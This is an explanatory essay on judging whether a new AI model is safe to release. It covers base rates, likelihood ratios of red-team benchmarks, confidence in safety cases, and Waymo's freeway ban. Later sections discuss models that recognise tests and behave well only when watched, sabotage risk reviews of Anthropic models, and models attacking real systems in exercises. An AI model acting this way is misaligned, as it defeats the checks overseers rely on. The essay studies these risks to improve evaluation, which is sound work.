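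The 22% is not the probability that the next model is unsafe, so the developer should not compare it with her threshold. It is a deliberately cautious figure, and L already accounts for how much worse a false release would be. To get a probability, she has to say what she would have believed about r before seeing any of the 12 models. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule treats every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. Averaged over all these values, the chance of 12 safe models in a row is 1/13, and the chance of 13 in a row is 1/14. The chance that the thirteenth is safe, given that the first 12 were, is

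(1/14) ÷ (1/13) = 13/14

The next model therefore has a 1 in 14 chance, or about 7%, of being unsafe. On this evidence alone, someone with L = 9 would release it and someone with L = 50 would not.

Laplace's starting point is strange for this purpose, because it implies that the developer's first model had a 50% chance of being unsafe. She could instead start from the industry's 20% and treat it as extra models she has already observed. If it counts as 5 models, 1 of them unsafe, the estimate for her next model is 1/(5 + 12), or about 6%. If it counts as 50 models, 10 of them unsafe, the estimate is 10/(50 + 12), or about 16%. The smaller weight makes sense if developers differ greatly in how safe their models are, and the larger one if they are similar.

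Someone with L = 9 would release the model at 6% and hold it at 16%. She can use both classes, but she has to judge how much developers differ. People can investigate that by comparing several developers' records.

The 12 models may also provide less evidence than 12 relevant cases would. Suppose the concern is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and only the last 3 of the 12 were capable enough in biology to help. The other 9 were safe because they could not cause this harm, so they provide almost no evidence about a model that can. With 3 relevant cases, the upper bound is 63%, and Laplace's rule gives 1 in 5, the same 20% that the developer was trying to avoid.

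Some of the 12 may have been unsafe without anyone finding out. If only half of unsafe models are discovered, the upper bound doubles to 44% and Laplace's estimate rises to about 14%. This problem is worst for the newest models, which are most like the next one, because their failures have had less time to appear. The cases may also not be independent. If the developer built all 12 with the same safeguard and nobody has yet found the way around it, the 12 releases amount to one test of that safeguard.

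### How far a driverless car must drive

The same arithmetic once seemed to make it impractical to prove driverless cars safe by driving them. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a 2016 calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute. They started from the 2013 United States rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, or 32,719 deaths that year. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. Measuring their rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time.

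Larger fleets have since removed much of this obstacle. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It still considers this too few miles to report deaths separately. That is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's calculation, since human drivers at the 2013 rate would have had only about three deaths over that distance.

The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list message. Larger fleets do not remove this difficulty. Waymo changes its software often, and in November 2025 it began taking passengers on California's freeways.

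### Waymo's freeway ban

In the running example, the past record is worrying and the evidence about the particular model is reassuring. For Waymo in November 2026, it was the other way round. Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

The first of these figures includes a correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American road safety institute IIHS, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

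On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

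Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions, corrective measures and an earlier nationwide pause, and Waymo had gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV imposed the ban on Waymo, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" with workers present. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Its cars can still use city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

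The 82% is not direct evidence about freeways, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on city streets. It has too few freeway miles for a meaningful comparison. The types of crash also differ: nearly two-thirds of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, relative to human drivers, were collisions at intersections or with pedestrians or cyclists, which are rare on freeways. The improvement was much smaller, at 48%, for rear-end crashes, which do happen on freeways.

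Even for city driving, the result depends on the comparison class and on what counts as a failure. IIHS counted crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, and found 76% fewer than for human drivers in Phoenix but 35% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, though from a small sample.

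City miles are some evidence about freeway driving, because the same company makes the cars and a car that reliably notices cyclists probably sees well in general. But they are a poor comparison class for the failure that worried the DMV. A car that drives into a closed lane seems to have failed to understand that the lane is closed, which is a different problem from failing to avoid a visible obstacle. Crash statistics also omit this failure unless the car hits something. The lack of injuries is not very reassuring either, since even ten harmless entries into construction zones would leave an upper bound of 26% on the chance of a collision per entry.

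Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its old miles. Waymo combines results from different software versions because splitting them would leave too few miles for each, and says that recent versions account for a growing share. Software changes could also have made the May incidents out of date if the corrections had worked, but the November incidents were evidence that they had not worked well enough.

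The DMV in effect relied on a much smaller comparison class, freeway driving after the May corrections, and that seems to have been right. This class contained repeated failures with an apparent common cause, which are better evidence about construction zones than millions of uneventful miles elsewhere. The DMV also applied its conclusion only to freeways.

The ban could still be a false hold. Some passengers will travel by freeway with human drivers instead, and if Waymo's cars would have crashed less often than those drivers, more people will be hurt. Waymo intends to publish separate freeway results once it has driven enough miles there, but those miles will accumulate more slowly while its driverless cars are off the freeways.

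## How much a safety case can show

The other estimate in the running example is the safety team's 1%. Whether a safety case can support a figure this low depends on how strongly each piece of evidence favours safety and how much doubt accumulates in the steps from the evidence to the conclusion.

### From the conclusion down to the evidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, analyze a fragment of a hypothetical case about cyberattacks. One of its claims is that the AI system poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the argument relies on a claim that the developer will detect any new kind of attack and take the system offline within 7 days of the attack appearing. That claim has three parts: monitoring will detect the attack within 1 day, staff will revise the safety case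 within another 5 days, and the system will go offline within 1 day after that.

Each of these claims needs evidence and an assumption that makes the evidence relevant. For example, the evidence might be a successful rehearsal of the shutdown, and the assumption might be that the rehearsal resembled real conditions. Barrett and colleagues call an objection to any part of the argument a defeater. One of their examples is that staff under pressure to keep the system online may not follow the shutdown procedure, so a real shutdown could fail even though the rehearsal succeeded.

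High confidence in a claim does not mean that the evidence for it is strong. Suppose the developer was 95% sure before the rehearsal that the shutdown would work, and 96% sure afterwards. The likelihood ratio of the rehearsal, meaning the probability of its result if the shutdown would fail divided by the probability if it would work, was then about 0.8. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all. A second rehearsal with the same staff would probably add even less, because the developer would expect it to succeed whether or not a real shutdown would.

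### What a clean result is worth

For tests of a model's behaviour, we can sometimes calculate the likelihood ratio. Suppose an unsafe model responds harmfully to a share p of prompts and a safe model to a smaller share s. If the responses to n prompts are independent, the unsafe model gets a clean result with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and the safe one with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Therefore

likelihood ratio of a clean result = ((1 − p)/(1 − s))ⁿ

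*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies this to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and a safe model does so half as often, 59% of unsafe models and 77% of safe ones will get a clean result. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety. If both rates are ten times higher, the ratio falls to 0.07, and a clean result is about 14 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Clean results are better evidence about common harms because an unsafe model would probably have produced at least one harmful response.

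A developer can also use a clean result to put an upper bound on the harm rate, as with the 12 safe models earlier. For large tests, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 becomes np ≈ 3. A clean result on 520 prompts therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.6%.

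Solving the same equation for n gives the smallest test that no more than 5% of unsafe models would pass. The table also shows how many prompts a test needs for a clean result to reach a given likelihood ratio, if safe models are harmful half as often as unsafe ones.

| Harm rate of an unsafe model | At most 5% of unsafe models pass | Likelihood ratio of 1/2 | Likelihood ratio of 1/10 | Likelihood ratio of 1/100 |
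|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the share of unsafe models that pass divided by the share of safe models that pass. If 5% of unsafe models pass, the ratio is close to 1/20 only when almost all safe models pass. With 2,995 prompts, only 22% of safe models with a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 would pass, so the ratio is 0.05/0.22, or about 0.22. How low a ratio a developer needs depends on her loss ratio and on the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe.

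Requiring a test with no harmful responses can mean ignoring good evidence of safety. If unsafe models respond harmfully to one in 100 prompts, and safe models half as often, we would expect an unsafe model to give about five harmful responses to 520 prompts. A single harmful response is about seven times as likely from a safe model, so it favours safety. If unsafe models respond harmfully to only one in 1,000 prompts, and safe models again half as often, a single harmful response favours the model being unsafe, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54.

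### Harms too rare for a benchmark

Each time the harm rate falls by a factor of ten, the test has to be ten times longer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible test. At that size, a clean result cannot lower the likelihood ratio even to 1/2 if the unsafe model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Lowering it to 1/10 requires a harm rate of at least 4.6 in 100,000.

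The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about budgets. A developer who could run 10 million sufficiently different prompts could test for harm rates 100 times lower. The paper does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, since nobody has good estimates of how often a model would give real help with, say, a biological weapon. But if the rate is that low, the developer needs evidence other than a clean benchmark result.

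Testers can partly escape this limit by looking for something more common than the final harm, such as partial help with a dangerous task, or by using prompts that expose unsafe models more reliably. Suppose a team of experts who adapt each attempt to the model's last response can get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.90, or 1/9. If fixed prompts drew harmful responses from unsafe models once in 1,000 times, and from safe ones half as often, testers would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to reach the same ratio. The experts' whole campaign counts as one trial even if they sent 100 prompts, because each prompt depended on the responses to earlier ones.

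### When a pass means little

The experts' failure is evidence of safety only because they would succeed far less often against safe models than against unsafe ones. If they could get harmful output from 90% of both, the ratio would be 0.10/0.10, or 1, and their failure would be no evidence at all. Passing a test is also no evidence if every model passes it, perhaps because developers have trained their models to refuse those particular prompts.

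Developers can estimate how often unsafe models would pass a test by running it on a model they know to be dangerous. They often build such models, but *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* says that almost none report the result. The pass rate of safe models is harder to estimate because this requires models known to be safe.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed case. How strongly this suggests that the models are safe depends on how often a model inclined to sabotage would have done so in these tests.

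Test prompts are also less independent than the formula assumes, because they are often variations on a few templates. Suppose the 520 prompts come in groups of 25 and responses within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The test is then equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.6% to about 2%.

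Even a large and varied test may not resemble real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Some difference is to be expected, because such tests are meant to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. But there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against, and a clean test result puts no limit on harm in real use unless we have some reason to think the test resembles that use.

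### Seven claims at 99.3%

A safety case may need many claims to be true at once. The cyberattack fragment has seven components: the three smaller claims, an assumption for each that its evidence is relevant, and an assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay. If the components are independent and each has probability c, the probability that all seven hold is c⁷. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires

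c = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%

With 95% confidence in each of the seven components, total confidence would be only 70%. A total of 99% would require about 99.86% confidence in each. A complete safety case has many more than seven components, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day. With invented but more modest figures of 60% to 90%, total confidence in Barrett and colleagues' fragment is 17%.

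This 17% is not the probability that the system is safe, because the argument can fail without anyone being harmed. If the developer takes 9 days to shut the system down instead of 7, the argument fails, but there is no harm unless someone uses the system for a new kind of attack. The safety team's 1% may not be its doubt about the argument either, since the team could be 95% confident in an argument that the probability of danger is at most 1%. To combine the 95% and the 1% into a single probability, the team would also have to estimate the risk if the argument is wrong.

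Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the components are independent, which they probably are not. The same budget and staff may support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown, so these may succeed or fail together. When every claim has to hold, this makes the probability that the whole argument holds higher than the product. If all seven components always held or failed together, 95% confidence in each would give 95% confidence overall.

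Barrett and colleagues also use a second method, which adds up the components' chances of failing. If each of the seven components has a 0.7% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is no more than 7 × 0.7%, or about 5%. This upper limit holds even if the failures aren't independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption here too. So 99.3% confidence in each component is always enough for 95% overall, but it may be more than the developer needs.

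Under both methods, the calculated confidence falls when a developer writes down an assumption that she had previously left unstated, even though the argument has not become any weaker. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who proposed these calculations, recommend using the results to compare versions of an argument rather than as absolute probabilities. Practitioners seem even more sceptical. Of 19 interviewed about confidence in safety cases, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. The 99.3% is therefore better evidence of how quickly small doubts add up than of the standard a real safety case should meet.

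### Alternative lines of argument

The calculation changes if a developer has two arguments, either of which would be enough by itself. Suppose each has a 90% chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so there is a 99% chance that at least one is sound.

A safety case is weaker when its arguments share an assumption that could be false. Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, and both rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that both fail is then about 5.3%, compared with 1% if they failed independently. Two arguments that both depend on the model behaving normally during tests may therefore provide little more assurance than one.

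METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how this works in a real case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe, such as tampering with the training data of later models, and had to show that the risk from each was low. It also made four general claims:

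- its training was unlikely to give the model dangerous goals;
- its tests had found no sign of such goals;
- the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests;
- limits on the model's abilities, together with monitoring, would make ambitious sabotage very difficult.

These claims partly back each other up. If training did produce dangerous goals, the tests might reveal them, and if the tests did not, the model might still be unable to act on those goals. But the clean test results are reassuring only if the model could not hide its goals, and METR was uncertain about that.

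METR found significant problems with the reasoning for three of the eight routes and three of the four general claims. It still agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a new model does not have that evidence.

### Models that recognise tests

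METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over whether the model had realised it was being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked the models which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

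Models also seem to distinguish test prompts from real ones internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell the two apart using the internal activity of each of six models.

Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted, and a model that notices may not change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. Some evidence suggests that models do notice unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

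A model that recognises a test could behave worse because a simulation has no real consequences, which would make a safety case too pessimistic. It could also behave better because someone is watching. This is more serious for a release decision, because longer tests do not help. Suppose 10% of unsafe models would recognise a test and behave well throughout. However many prompts the testers use, at least 10% of unsafe models will pass, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result can never fall below 0.10. Any figures in the table above that assume a lower ratio would then be too optimistic. Making the tests more realistic would reduce the 10%, and evidence from monitoring real use would avoid the problem.

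### Authors who argue for safety

A developer writing a safety case knows what conclusion she wants to reach. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that this harms researchers' judgement by encouraging them to look for reasons a model is safe instead of collecting evidence either way. Buhl and colleagues expect writing a safety case to have some benefit, since a developer who has to write out her argument may notice gaps in it. Both effects seem plausible, and which is larger may depend on whether she can still change the model or delay its release when she finds a gap.

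Selective reporting can make a safety case misleading even if every statement in it is true. Suppose safe models always pass a certain kind of test and unsafe models pass half the time. One pass then has a likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) of 0.5. But if the developer ran five independent tests of this kind and reported only one that the model passed, the ratio is about 0.97, because 97% of unsafe models would pass at least one. A reader who doesn't know about the other four tests will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

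*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases from the perspective of safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk producing what engineers call "paper safety", meaning documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Most proposed AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished system, and their argument is that the system is safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it.

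In aerospace, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the aircraft goes out of service. Engineers test how well engines withstand bird strikes, but the case rests mainly on decisions they made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. A comparable AI safety case would include what the developer removed from the training data, how it changed the training in response to concerns, and what it will monitor after release.

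This criticism also weakens a common argument for using safety cases in AI, that they have worked in aviation and nuclear power. The record of those industries is a poor guide to AI safety cases that leave out most of what engineers in those industries do. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works even in older industries, although most practitioners believe it does.

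Evidence about development could be especially useful for harms too rare to find by testing, but it may be harder to interpret for AI than for aircraft. An engineer can calculate how much a thicker part reduces the chance of a fracture, whereas an AI developer usually cannot say how much a change in training data reduces the chance of a dangerous response. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work well for AI.

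### Hazards that nobody listed

A safety case can correctly analyze every hazard it covers and still omit an important one. This is partly why even a careful analysis of the Shuttle before Challenger would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five. Feakins and colleagues say it is still unclear which hazards an AI safety case should include. Some authors consider only catastrophes above a threshold of deaths or damage, which leaves out lesser harms from the same causes.

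Anthropic's risk reports illustrate the difficulty. METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on a later report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought it odd that the company had left cyberattacks out of its main threats. After its models attacked real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe and that it had never tested this kind of scenario.

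### What outside challenge can fix

Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument at least lets other people find its faults. For example, the research argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument and thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

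METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that, on this evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own later tests suggested that the model could not do this research by itself, as did the absence of public reports of such automation.

Developers sometimes accept such criticism. Anthropic largely agreed with two reviews of its first sabotage report, one by METR and one by an internal team, and saw many ways to improve the report and its safeguards. For its Opus 4.6 review, METR privately received an unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions, which led it to drop or downgrade some of its objections.

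Outside reviewers are best at finding faults that are visible in the argument, such as a miscounted answer or an unsupported claim. They can also uncover selective reporting if they can see the tests that the developer left out. They are less helpful with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because more tests of the same kind will give the same clean results.

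## Combining a base rate with safety evidence

A decision-maker with a base rate of 20% and a safety case estimate of 1% can use both. She can treat the base rate as her belief before looking at the model in detail, then adjust it by as much as the strength of the safety evidence warrants.

### Updating the base rate

A base rate of 20% gives odds of 0.25 that the model is unsafe. The safety team's 1% gives odds of 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. Evidence that moves the first figure to the second must have a likelihood ratio of

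0.0101/0.25 ≈ 0.04

so a safe model must be about 25 times as likely as an unsafe one to produce it. Suppose the team's evidence is a set of tests that 95% of safe models would pass, but that 30% of unsafe models would pass too. For a model that passes:

- likelihood ratio: 0.30/0.95 ≈ 0.316
- odds after the tests: 0.25 × 0.316 ≈ 0.079
- probability unsafe: 0.079/1.079 ≈ 7.3%

This probability is below the 10% threshold for L = 9 and above the 2% threshold for L = 50, so the first decision-maker should release the model and the second should hold it. The 7.3% lies between the two original estimates, but it is not an average of them. A weaker test would have left the probability close to 20%, and a strong enough test would have lowered it below 1%.

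The safety team's 1% does not appear in this calculation, because nobody can tell how strong the team's evidence is from its conclusion alone. The team must have started from some belief about the model, and the same 1% implies very different evidence depending on what that was:

| Team's starting probability | Likelihood ratio implied by its 1% | Result from a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.010 | 0.25% |
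| 20% | 0.040 | 1% |
| 5% | 0.19 | 4.6% |

If the team started from the base rate, its 1% estimate already combines the base rate with the safety evidence, and the decision-maker should not update again. If it started from 5% because it trusted its own training methods, most of the reassurance came from that trust. She should ask the team for a likelihood ratio, or at least for the probability it started from.

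*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI systems already in use. Organisations would start with the base rate of harm in their field, which would differ between medical imaging and algorithmic trading, and revise their estimate as they record incidents.

### How strong the evidence must be

The decision-maker can also work out what evidence she needs before anyone runs a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* derives this standard by applying the release rule to the odds after the evidence:

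prior odds × likelihood ratio ≤ 1/L

Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

With prior odds of 0.25, the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(9 × 0.25) = 0.44 for L = 9 and 1/(50 × 0.25) = 0.08 for L = 50. The tests above have a ratio of 0.316, which is low enough for L = 9 but not for L = 50. If 95% of safe models pass, a decision-maker with L = 9 can accept a test that up to 42% of unsafe models would pass, while one with L = 50 needs a test that at most 7.6% would pass.

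At L = 4, the flip point for the base rate, the standard is exactly 1.

The choice of reference class therefore affects how much evidence to demand. If the right base rate were 5% instead of 20%, the standard for L = 50 would be 0.38, and the same tests would meet it. A developer who writes down L in advance should also write down the base rate and the resulting standard.

### When the argument may be unsound

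The likelihood ratio is easiest to estimate for a test, where one can at least ask how often unsafe models would pass. It is harder to say how often a developer with an unsafe model could write a convincing safety case. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest another method. They point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is therefore

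(claimed risk × chance the argument is sound) + (fallback risk × chance it is unsound)

where the fallback risk is the probability that the model is unsafe if the argument fails. Suppose the decision-maker is 90% confident in the safety case and falls back on the base rate:

(1% × 0.90) + (20% × 0.10) = 0.9% + 2.0% = 2.9%

She should release the model at L = 9 and hold it at L = 50. More than two-thirds of the 2.9% comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If she is 90% confident in the argument, even a safety case with a risk estimate of zero would leave a probability of 2.0%, just above the exact threshold of 1.96% for L = 50.

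To find how much confidence she needs, call the chance of soundness s and set the total equal to the threshold:

0.01s + 0.20(1 − s) = 1/51, so s ≈ 94.9%

At L = 9 she needs only about 53%. The 94.9% is almost the same as the 95% total confidence in Barrett and colleagues' seven-part fragment, which required 99.3% confidence in every part.

Barrett and colleagues compare the claim in a safety case to a weather forecast, and confidence in the case to the forecaster's record of being right. They note that a developer can make a stronger claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more, but they do not specify how to combine the two figures. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, a claim of 1.5% with 98% confidence gives a total of 1.87%, which is low enough for L = 50, although the total for the claim of 1% with 90% confidence was too high.

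*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses a similar split to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software for decades of flights. If regulators are 99% sure that the software contains no dangerous faults, it has at least a 99% chance of never failing dangerously, and they need a fallback estimate of the risk only for the other 1%. Nobody could be this confident that a frontier AI model has no faults, so its fallback risk matters more.

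The base rate is only a first guess at the fallback risk. If the argument fails but the test results are still valid, the decision-maker can use 7.3% instead of 20% as the fallback risk, which makes the total risk about 1.6%. She could then release the model even at L = 50. But the argument might have failed because the model recognised the tests, in which case the results are no longer good evidence. The fallback risk could also be higher than the base rate, because unsound arguments may be more common for unsafe models. If it were 40%, the total risk would be 4.9%.

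### A collider and a missing base rate

Ord and colleagues developed their formula for catastrophes that experts consider almost impossible. Suppose the risk estimate in a report is one in a billion, the chance that the report's argument is flawed is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The total risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's estimate.

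Ord and colleagues give several estimates of how often scientific work goes wrong. One analysis suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Because hospitals get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable error rate for each simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

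These figures are only a rough guide to how sound a safety case is likely to be. Many of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, which need not affect a paper's conclusion, while retractions miss serious flaws that nobody has noticed. Ord and colleagues also distinguish errors in calculation from inadequate models and theories. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, an omission that repeating their arithmetic would not have revealed.

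The paper's main case is about particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people worried that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could turn the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and they calculated that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

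The safety argument did turn out to be unsound, although the collider was not dangerous. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues asked how to keep the expected number of deaths from the Large Hadron Collider below 1,000, given that a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) takes up this argument for courts, and reports that the physicist Michelangelo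 Mangano had spoken of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small has almost no effect on the overall chance of disaster, which depends on how likely the safety argument is to be wrong and how likely disaster would be if it were.

Doubt about the safety team's 1% raises the estimated risk because the base rate, 20%, is higher. If the safety case had claimed 30%, doubt about it would have lowered the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could just as well lower the estimated risk as raise it, but they point out that when the claimed risk is tiny, almost any fallback risk is higher.

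The fallback risk is the weakest part of the collider calculation, since no one has a base rate for colliders that destroy planets. A decision-maker with a record of earlier AI models can base her fallback risk on that record, though her estimate may be wrong by a factor of two or three.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Both methods can make a model look much safer than it is if the decision-maker counts the same fact twice. She is most likely to do this with a developer's past record, because it can reasonably go into either the base rate or the safety case. In the earlier example, 12 safe models reduced the estimate from 20% to about 6% when the industry's record counted as 5 models. The odds fell from 1/4 to 1/16, so the record had a likelihood ratio of 1/4. If the safety case then cites the same 12 models as evidence that the developer's methods work, she may multiply by 1/4 again.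 The odds would become 1/64, a probability of 1.5%, and at L = 50 she would release the model without any tests of it.

If the reference class contains only models that developers released, the base rate may already reflect the safety tests. If all of those models passed the same tests as the new model, 20% is the share of passing models that turned out to be unsafe. The new model's pass then doesn't lower its probability of being unsafe from 20% to 7.3%. That probability would have been about 44% before testing. To update from 20%, the decision-maker needs evidence that wasn't available for the earlier models, such as the result of a new and harder test.

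The simplest safeguard is to list every fact that supports the estimate and assign each to either the base rate or the evidence. This would catch the repeated use of the 12 models, but someone would still have to find out which tests the earlier models had passed.

### Tests that share a weakness

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each new result is independent of the others once we know whether the model is safe. Suppose a model passes three tests, each of which 30% of unsafe and 95% of safe models would pass. If the tests are independent in this sense, the combined likelihood ratio is (0.30/0.95)³, or about 0.03, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 20% to 0.8%, which is low enough to justify release even at L = 50.

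Suppose again that 10% of unsafe models recognise tests and always behave well in them. The other unsafe models fail often enough that unsafe models as a whole still pass each test 30% of the time. About 11% of unsafe models will then pass all three tests, compared with 2.7% if the tests were independent. The probability that the model is unsafe rises to 3.1%, so someone with L = 50 should hold it.

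More tests of this kind would never be enough for her, because she needs a likelihood ratio of 0.08 and they could not bring it below 0.10. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the more general point that if a model uses the same strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits how much all the results together can show. Using different kinds of test does not help if the model recognises them all.

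### Assuming the worst prior

The calculations so far treat every unsafe model alike. A fuller analysis would give a probability to every possible harm rate, but few people could justify all those probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other reliability researchers have developed, assessors state only the beliefs they are prepared to defend. The method then uses the prior, or set of starting probabilities, that gives the least reassuring answer while still fitting those beliefs.

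*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to driverless cars. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's rate of fatal accidents is at most a hundredth of the human rate. She puts the other 10% on higher rates, without saying how high. She wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

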